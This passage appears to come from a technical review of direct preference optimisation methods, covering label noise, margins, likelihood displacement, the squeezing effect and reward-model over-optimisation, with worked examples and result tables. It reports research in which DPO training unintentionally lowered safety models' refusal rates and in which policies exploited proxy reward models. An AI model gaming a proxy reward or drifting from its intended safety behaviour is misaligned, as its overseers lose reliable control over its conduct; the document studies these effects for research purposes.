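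The last experiment used four answers and preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce. The first answer beat the second 99% of the time. The other win rates were all 75%, with the second beating the third, the third beating the first, and the fourth beating each of the others. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 99% preference. This explanation is doubtful, because when all pairs occur equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth answer and about 50% for the first. DPO's result must therefore depend on something else in the set-up, such as how the pairs were sampled.

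### What IPO leaves unsolved

IPO sets the same target for every pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, notes that this target corresponds to a margin of 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 62% of people prefer the winner. The target is the same for a harmless answer paired with a dangerous one as for two nearly identical summaries, so IPO understates clear preferences and overstates slight ones. If several people label each pair, the average of their votes gives a target that reflects the strength of the preference, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

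The penalty for moving away from the reference model is also the same for every prompt. Hu and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that as a result DPO, IPO and similar losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

Another problem is that IPO may have many solutions. The proof that its solution is unique assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can give. This never holds for a language model, because each prompt has a vast number of possible answers and the dataset usually contains two. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) shows that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same factor leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged.

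For example, suppose the reference model gives three answers with equal probability, and the data compare only the first two, with the first always preferred. With $\beta$ at 1, the IPO loss is lowest when the first answer is 1.65 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333 satisfy this, and so do 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99. The second policy is far from the reference model, but the IPO loss is the same for both. Like DPO, IPO therefore doesn't penalise probability that moves to unseen answers. To control the rest of the distribution, Jiang and colleagues add a term that trains the policy on the data used to make the reference model.

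IPO has not reliably improved on DPO for language models. In the Pythia experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, its performance also declined when the policy moved far from the reference model. Its results also depend on the settings. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got good results from IPO only after dividing by answer length, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and using a learning rate ten times lower than for most other methods.

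### Allowing for wrong labels

A single label can exaggerate a preference or be wrong. *ROPO* (2024) points out that DPO's weighting is risky when the policy is right and the label is wrong, because the wrong label then gets the most weight.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Its loss has the same form as the one used for Phoenix-VL 1.5, but the recorded label always counts for $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed label for $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is the margin, the weight on each pair is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, the ordinary DPO weight minus the error rate. This weight reaches zero when the predicted preference is $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, training stops widening the margin at 2.2, so even a pair with one label has a finite target. When several people have judged a pair, developers can use the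 share who preferred each answer instead of a guessed error rate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls these shares soft labels and describes a conservative version of IPO that also uses them.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a different approach. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

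$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The weight on each pair is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it is always larger than in DPO and never reaches zero. Robust DPO therefore gives more weight to wrong labels too, and relies on correct labels outnumbering them to offset their effect. In theory it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data, which is 25 times as many at an error rate of 40%.

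Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on the film-review task from Rafailov and colleagues, where a sentiment classifier gives the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and reversed 40% of the labels. With clean labels, DPO and PPO both reached a reward of 0.99.

| Training with 40% of labels reversed | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
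| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 0.87 |
| PPO, robust reward model | 0.94 |

The two losses that limit the margin most directly, IPO and conservative DPO, did worse than plain DPO. Robust DPO did best, although it pushes the margin up hardest. Limiting the margin may have slowed learning, as conservative DPO stops at a margin of only 0.41 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. PPO did worst of all, so having a separate reward model did not protect against wrong labels. The smaller differences mean little, since DPO's score varied between 0.72 and 0.93 during the run.

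The order was similar on Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed error rate of 10%. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 46%, conservative DPO by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. These results favour correcting for errors over limiting the margin. But robust DPO needs a good estimate of the error rate. Its theory also assumes every pair is equally likely to have a wrong label, although people probably disagree most about answers that are close in quality.

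Newer methods try to assess each preference pair separately. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalise the policy for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and report better robustness to noise than existing DPO variants. *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for labels that should be reversed or treated as undecided. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each pair.

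### Using the strength of a preference

Training can use how much better the winner is, if annotators or a scoring model have recorded it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the margin, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m - \Delta)$. In their main experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 2 gives an offset of 0.69, and a gap of 0.1 gives −2.3. At the start of training, the pair with the larger gap therefore has a weight of 0.67 and the near tie has a weight of 0.09, whereas DPO gives both 0.5.

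In offset DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so a pair with one label has the same extreme solution as it does without the offset. The offset can only change how fast training moves towards that solution.

Even so, offset DPO helped when data were scarce. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to be less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while offset DPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer. In summarisation, GPT-4 preferred offset DPO's summaries to DPO's between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the sampling error is about ten percentage points either way. The average of 54% is therefore weak evidence of an advantage.

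Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2023. As Amini and colleagues describe it, KTO trains on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, instead of pairs. But a single mark still doesn't show how many people would agree with it.

Viano and colleagues use ratings in two ways. With $g$ for the gap between the winner's rating and the loser's, their Rating DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of $g$ from the margin, much like offset DPO. Their ML-RDPO instead adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

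$$-\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(g - m)^2}{2V}$$

The constant $V$ is small when the ratings are reliable. With $V$ set to 0.01, the loss is lowest when the margin is almost exactly $g$. Strong and weak preferences therefore have different, finite targets. In theory, this deals with both the over-fitting in DPO and the uniform target in IPO.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which includes AI ratings, and tested each on two chat benchmarks with a Claude model as the judge. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and ML-RDPO in two. Methods that used only preferences or only ratings did less well. RDPO was also more consistent than ML-RDPO, and on average it beat RIPO, a version of IPO that adds the rating gap to the target. RDPO is the only one of these three without a finite target, so one would expect it to do worse than the other two if runaway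 margins were the main cause of DPO's weakness. The extra information in the ratings seems to have mattered more than runaway margins did.

That information must be fairly accurate, or the method must not give it too much weight. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO got worse quickly with a large weight on the ratings but hardly changed with a smaller one. ML-RDPO also beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

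Rho's method, MADPO, trains a reward model and uses it to estimate how clear each preference is. It then gives close pairs larger margins than the reward model suggests, and clear pairs smaller ones. The derivation assumes that both labels occur in the right proportions. When a pair has only one label, MADPO changes only the weight of the loss, so the extreme solution remains.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had a language model judge the summaries. The table gives each method's win rate against the original model minus its loss rate, across several sampling temperatures.

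| Training | Net win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45 points |
| MADPO, only holding back on clear pairs | 48 to 52 points |
| MADPO, only pushing harder on close pairs | 80 to 83 points |

MADPO addresses over-fitting to easy examples by holding back on clear pairs, but this brought a fairly small gain. Most of the improvement came from pushing harder on close pairs. When the model always chose its most probable token, full MADPO scored 5 points higher than the version that did not hold back, but the two were level at higher temperatures.

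Full MADPO beat IPO by 65 to 68 points, DPO by 31 to 35, and β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, by only 2 to 11. These results may understate how well IPO can perform, because Rho tried only values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and Tang and colleagues had found that squared losses work best on summarisation at much larger values.

Offset DPO gives more weight to clear preferences and MADPO to close ones, yet both did better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts. The experiments used different models and settings, so neither result establishes which pairs deserve more weight. Researchers are still looking for the right scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, combines margins based on the strength of each preference with a separate scale for each prompt.

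*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the scores of a reward model. This method performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased. The result gives some support to the idea that a reward model can protect the policy, but biased data are a different problem from unanimous labels.

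### An experiment that could isolate the cause

Replacing DPO with IPO on a language model can't show whether one-sided labels cause the damage, because the switch also changes the size of the updates and how each pair's influence fades during training. A better test would keep the DPO loss and the answers fixed and change only the labels.

Researchers could use a scoring model as the true reward and calculate from it what share of people would prefer each answer. They could then label the same pairs in three ways:

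| Dataset | Label when 80% of people would prefer A | Looks unanimous? | Contains wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | One vote, with an 80% chance of being for A | Yes | Yes |
| Clean | A always wins | Yes | No |
| Graded | 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B | No | No |

They would use DPO to train the same starting model on each dataset, for the same number of steps and at several values of $\beta$, and score answers to new prompts with the true reward. If Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are right about the cause, answer quality should eventually fall after training on the sampled and clean datasets, but not after training on the graded one. Raising $\beta$ should also help less and less as training continues on the first two. A decline with the sampled dataset alone would suggest that wrong labels are the cause. If quality fell equally with all three, the cause would have to be something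 they share, such as probability moving to answers outside the data.

Researchers could use the same datasets to test whether under-fitting the reward model is what protects RLHF. They would train several reward models on the clean labels, stop each at a different point, and optimise a policy against each with the same $\beta$. If so, the policies should be worse for reward models that fit the labels more closely.

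## Why do preferred answers become less likely?

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other answers. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, also observed it on held-out pairs, so it isn't confined to the training data.

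The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin. Take the worked pair from earlier, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and suppose that training makes both answers less likely:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −44 | −56 |
| Difference | −4 | −14 |
| Implicit reward (difference times 0.1) | −0.4 | −1.4 |

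The margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31, although the preferred answer is now about 55 times less likely. In the original example, the preferred answer became about seven times more likely, yet the loss was higher, at 0.47.

When these two answers become less likely, they free hardly any probability for other answers, because a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. But each update also changes the probabilities of many related answers, and together those changes can alter what the model usually writes.

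### Many policies with the same loss

Xu and colleagues' counterexample, mentioned earlier, has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for these two answers, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

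The third answer doesn't appear in the formula. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 for the three answers give the same loss as 0.1, 0 and 0.9. Xu and colleagues point out that PPO could not produce the policy that mostly gives the third answer, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

That protection depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. Suppose the unseen answer's reference probability is 0.001 instead, the other two answers share the rest equally, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Consider the policy that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, the rejected answer 0 and the unseen answer 0.9. It is the best policy for a reward that puts the unseen answer 0.84 above the preferred one, and the rejected answer infinitely far below both. If a reward model mistakenly assigned these rewards, PPO would be optimising towards the same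 policy.

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper on over-optimisation gives a similar example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels. One label ranks the first answer above the second, and the other ranks the second above the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can achieve this by giving them a probability of 0.5 each, or by giving them 0.001 each and the remaining 0.998 to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In the limit, the policy always gives the third answer.

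However, nothing in this example pushes the policy towards the unseen answer, because the reference model already minimises the loss and the gradients from the two labels cancel at the start of training. The example shows only that if something else moves the policy towards that answer, the loss won't move it back.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether training drifts in this way. They built a small decision tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible paths. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the paths, then used DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference between two of them. With all three methods, a lot of probability ended up on paths the network never saw in training, usually on a few of them. The probability of the paths in the preference pair often fell sharply. DPO's results varied from run to run, and in some runs the preferred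 path kept much of its probability.

Rafailov and colleagues chose a single pair to exaggerate the shortage of data. The result still suggests that replacing DPO's logistic function with the one from IPO or SLiC does not fix the problem, because all these losses depend only on the margin. How the network's weights link one answer to another determines which of the many solutions training reaches.

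### Answers that share internal representations

For a small training step on one pair, a simple condition determines whether the preferred answer becomes less likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. DPO moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

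If the two answers depend on the weights in unrelated ways, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is near zero and the preferred answer becomes more likely. If they depend on the same weights in similar ways, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's. When $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the preferred answer becomes less likely.

Razin and colleagues traced this overlap to the last steps of the network's computation. The network converts the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

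In a simplified case, each vector is a single number on a scale from negative to positive: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". The model initially assigns probabilities of 0.85 to "No", 0.10 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "Never". To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding by the difference between their vectors, $-1 - (-2) = 1$, times a step size. With a step size of 2, the scores change by −4 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The loss falls because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the probability of "No" drops to 0.13, while that of "Yes" rises to 0.86.

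Training also adjusts the token vectors, which by itself makes the preferred token more likely. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, training on one such pair could never make the preferred token less likely. The displacement in this case comes from changing the hidden embedding, which all the tokens share.

They tested this with real models and very simple data. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and each answer was one token. After SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, then repeated this for up to ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

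| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Opposite or different tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

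When the pair was "Yes" and "No", most of the probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The results were similar with IPO and in models that had not had the round of SFT. Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can happen without them.

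For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity. If $s_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred answer, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer, the *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

$$s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2$$

The score resembles the condition on the gradients with its sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The formula is this simple because it sets many coefficients to one, although they vary in practice and some are negative.

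The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers trained models separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only the last hidden embeddings, failed to predict displacement.

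The score partly measures length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, while swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter data.

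Public datasets contain many pairs of similar answers. In UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found one pair in which both answers are the single word "Female", and another in which both use almost the same words to describe someone taking a coke from a cooler. The identical pair has no effect on training because its two gradients cancel. The near-identical pair is riskier because DPO trains the model to favour one of two answers that are almost equally good.

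### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, which concerns where the lost probability goes. When training pushes down one token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities. With step size $\eta$, each of these tokens' new probability is proportional to

$$\pi_i\, e^{\eta \pi_i}$$

Tokens that were already likely therefore gain most. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, unlikely tokens can lose even though training has not pushed them down. Here is an example with four tokens and $\eta$ at 1:

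| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down token D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A's probability rises by 0.10, with nearly all of the gain coming from B and C. If A is pushed down instead, every other token gains. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of probability on the most likely token the *squeezing effect*. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is often the case when another model or a person wrote it.

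The example leaves out DPO's push on the preferred answer. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, and training adjusts the scores directly, the side effects of the two pushes cancel. The preferred token becomes more likely, and the tokens outside the pair keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Squeezing in real DPO must therefore arise where the side effects don't cancel, for instance after the two answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland prove squeezing only for a simple classifier, and acknowledge that it becomes more complicated in whole answers.

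Their experiments support it for language models. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of many other texts, including rephrased answers and strings of random words. Every kind of text they tracked became less likely during DPO, but the log-probabilities of rephrased preferred answers fell more slowly than those of rephrased rejected answers.

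To find where the missing probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose only from −130 to −90. The model had shifted much more probability to the tokens it already favoured, which may explain why DPO models sometimes repeat phrases. But eight passes is more than usual, since many DPO runs stop after one.

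*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, links squeezing to rejected answers that the model can already distinguish from good ones. DPO reduces the weight of pairs with such answers, but often not by enough to stop their noisy gradients from doing damage.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers, so squeezing may matter there too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

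### When the fall is harmless

Some decline in the preferred answers is expected if the reference model has learned to imitate them, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. The preferred answers are then roughly what the reference model would write, and for answers drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

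This average must therefore fall whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, even if the policy is ideal. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ had log-ratios of −0.295 and 0.705. Weighted by the reference model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they average −0.095. The average would be the same if PPO had found this policy.

This equation does not show that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely, because preferred answers are only approximately samples from the reference model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, preferred answers became more likely when the two answers in each pair were sufficiently different. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers have nevertheless concluded from the equation that the decrease is inevitable.

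Quality can also improve while preferred answers become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the fall in log-probability on held-out summaries. Win rates rose with moderate falls and then declined with larger ones, much as they did when plotted against KL divergence.

A fall in the probability of a preferred answer is not always a bad sign, because the preferred answer is only the better of two, and both may be poor. In the delta-learning experiments, the preferred answers often came from models no better than the one in training. A model that has improved should become less likely to write such answers.

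### When it is dangerous

When preferred answers become less likely, the danger depends on which answers replace them. Razin and colleagues showed this by training two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither of the answers were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

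After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma-2B-IT refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training the model with DPO to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely. The main alternative to refusing is complying, so much of the probability moved to compliant answers. An ordinary question has many good answers, so displaced probability is more likely to move to one of them. Razin and colleagues similarly note that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

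The damage occurred even though these models were trained on answers they had written themselves (on-policy data). On-policy answers should reduce squeezing, because the model is more likely to produce the rejected answer. But a model that has already had some safety training tends to refuse in both answers, and its internal representations of the two refusals overlap heavily.

Developers can't tell which kind of displacement is happening from the log-probability of the preferred answers, because it falls in both. They have to sample new answers during training and judge them, particularly on prompts where a wrong answer could do harm.

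### Changing the data

In the refusal experiment, DPO made the models refuse more often after Razin and colleagues removed similar pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Most of the pairs they removed had two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on human-labelled answers from a variety of models also avoided displacement. However, the filtering discards at least 85% of the dataset, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether it improves general chat.

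Ren and Sutherland tried changing the SFT stage instead. They fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. ChatGPT and Claude then compared its answers with those of a model that had followed the usual procedure:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
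| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after imitating rejected answers, but better afterwards. The judges disagreed about how much better, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Adding a term for the preferred answer

Another remedy is to make the loss depend on the preferred answer's own probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

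$$-\log \sigma\left(m_\theta - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

In the worked pair, the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 4. If $\lambda$ is 5, the penalty is $0.1 \times 5 \times 4 = 2$. With this penalty, the adjusted margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31, which is higher than the 0.69 at the start of training. The version in which the preferred answer became more likely has no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.47.

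Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, combines SFT and preference training and has no reference model. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a term that compares the odds of the two answers. The odds are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The odds term could improve while both answers became less likely, but the SFT loss would then increase. Razin and colleagues left open whether ORPO suffers from displacement.

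Adding an SFT term with weight $\lambda$ to DPO raises the rate of change of the preferred answer's log-probability by $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$, so the term always pushes that probability upward. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did.

An SFT term also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which is a drawback when those answers are weak, as Geng and colleagues' experiments showed. Such a term therefore makes most sense when the developer wants the model to give the preferred answers.

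### Pushing less on the rejected answer

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$, usually a little below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - f\, \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

With $f$ at 0.5, the loss is 0.55 when both answers in the worked pair fall and 0.53 when the preferred answer rises, so the second version is now slightly better. With $f$ at 0.95, the losses are 0.33 and 0.48, so the version with displacement is still better. A factor close to 1 therefore reduces the incentive for displacement but doesn't remove it.

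Yang and colleagues proved that, after one training step, the difference between the preferred answer's log-probability under DPO-Shift and under DPO is proportional to $(1-f)\, g_w \cdot g_l$. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive 71% of the time, so a smaller $f$ usually makes the preferred answer more likely. It also usually reduces the margin over the rejected answer, and the model then ranks fewer pairs correctly. When they tried $f = 1.05$, which penalises rejected answers more than DPO does, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

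DPO-Shift made preferred answers much more likely than DPO did, but improved chat quality only slightly and unevenly. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each of two models and scored the results with MT-Bench, an 80-question chat test marked out of 10. On Llama 3 8B, seven settings beat DPO, and the best scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51. On Qwen 2 7B, only three did, and the best scored 7.04 against 6.88. With so many settings and so few questions, the best scores are probably partly due to luck. DPO-Shift beat DPO more clearly when a judge model also considered how close each answer was to a reference answer, but that test favours a method designed to keep the model close to such answers.

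### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, examine the KL penalty as a possible cause. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the probabilities of answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy for that objective gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. This is because the function that defines the KL divergence, $t \log t$, is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

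SquaredPO, a method from Pipano and colleagues, uses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ instead, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This changes $\log t$ in the loss to $(\log t)/t$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $t$. If a preferred answer becomes 55 times less likely, the effective $\beta$ for that answer becomes 55 times as large. In the worked pair, the preferred answer's implicit reward would be −21.8 instead of −0.4. Pipano and colleagues proved that a minimum at or above 1 is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

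When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts for four passes through the data, 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass under DPO kept becoming less likely in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%, so the near-universal decline is not a general property of DPO. The percentages measure only whether the decline continued. On average, preferred answers still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO.

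GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the original Llama model. The table includes χPO, another variant of DPO with a different penalty.

| Passes | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's at any point. It may simply have changed the model less. All three methods used a $\beta$ of 0.01, but the same value has very different effects in different losses. Under SquaredPO, a pair reaches a margin of 3, and loses most of its influence, once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by about 4.25. Under DPO, the gap between the two log-ratios would have to reach 300 for the same margin.

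A fairer test would compare SquaredPO with DPO at a larger $\beta$, because a larger $\beta$ also restrains the policy. The $\beta$ used here is about a thousandth of the value that worked best for DPO in Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO either, so it might do better with other settings.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes how training minimises it. The paper attributes squeezing to the updates that make rejected answers less likely, which cause errors to grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from supervised learning, discourages movement in those directions, and the paper's theory predicts that it will reduce squeezing.

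## Does quality fall as direct training goes on?

Quality often falls as direct training goes on. DPO and similar methods usually improve a model's answers at first, but the answers can get worse as the policy moves further from the reference model, sometimes before the first pass through the data ends. The same decline happens in RLHF, where researchers first measured it carefully.

### Over-optimisation in RLHF

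Tracking the decline closely with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' answers with the gold model. Since the gold model defined the true reward, any gap between its score and the proxy's was the proxy's error.

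The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under PPO closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on things like the size of the proxy. The gain peaks where the slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero:

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

The gain is back to zero when $\log d = a/b$. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, the peak comes at $d = e$, which is a KL of about 7.4, and the gain is gone at $d = e^2$, a KL of about 55:

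| KL divergence | 1 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.30 |

Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the law puts the loss of the whole gain at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak. (It probably fails very close to zero, where it implies an infinite slope.)

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

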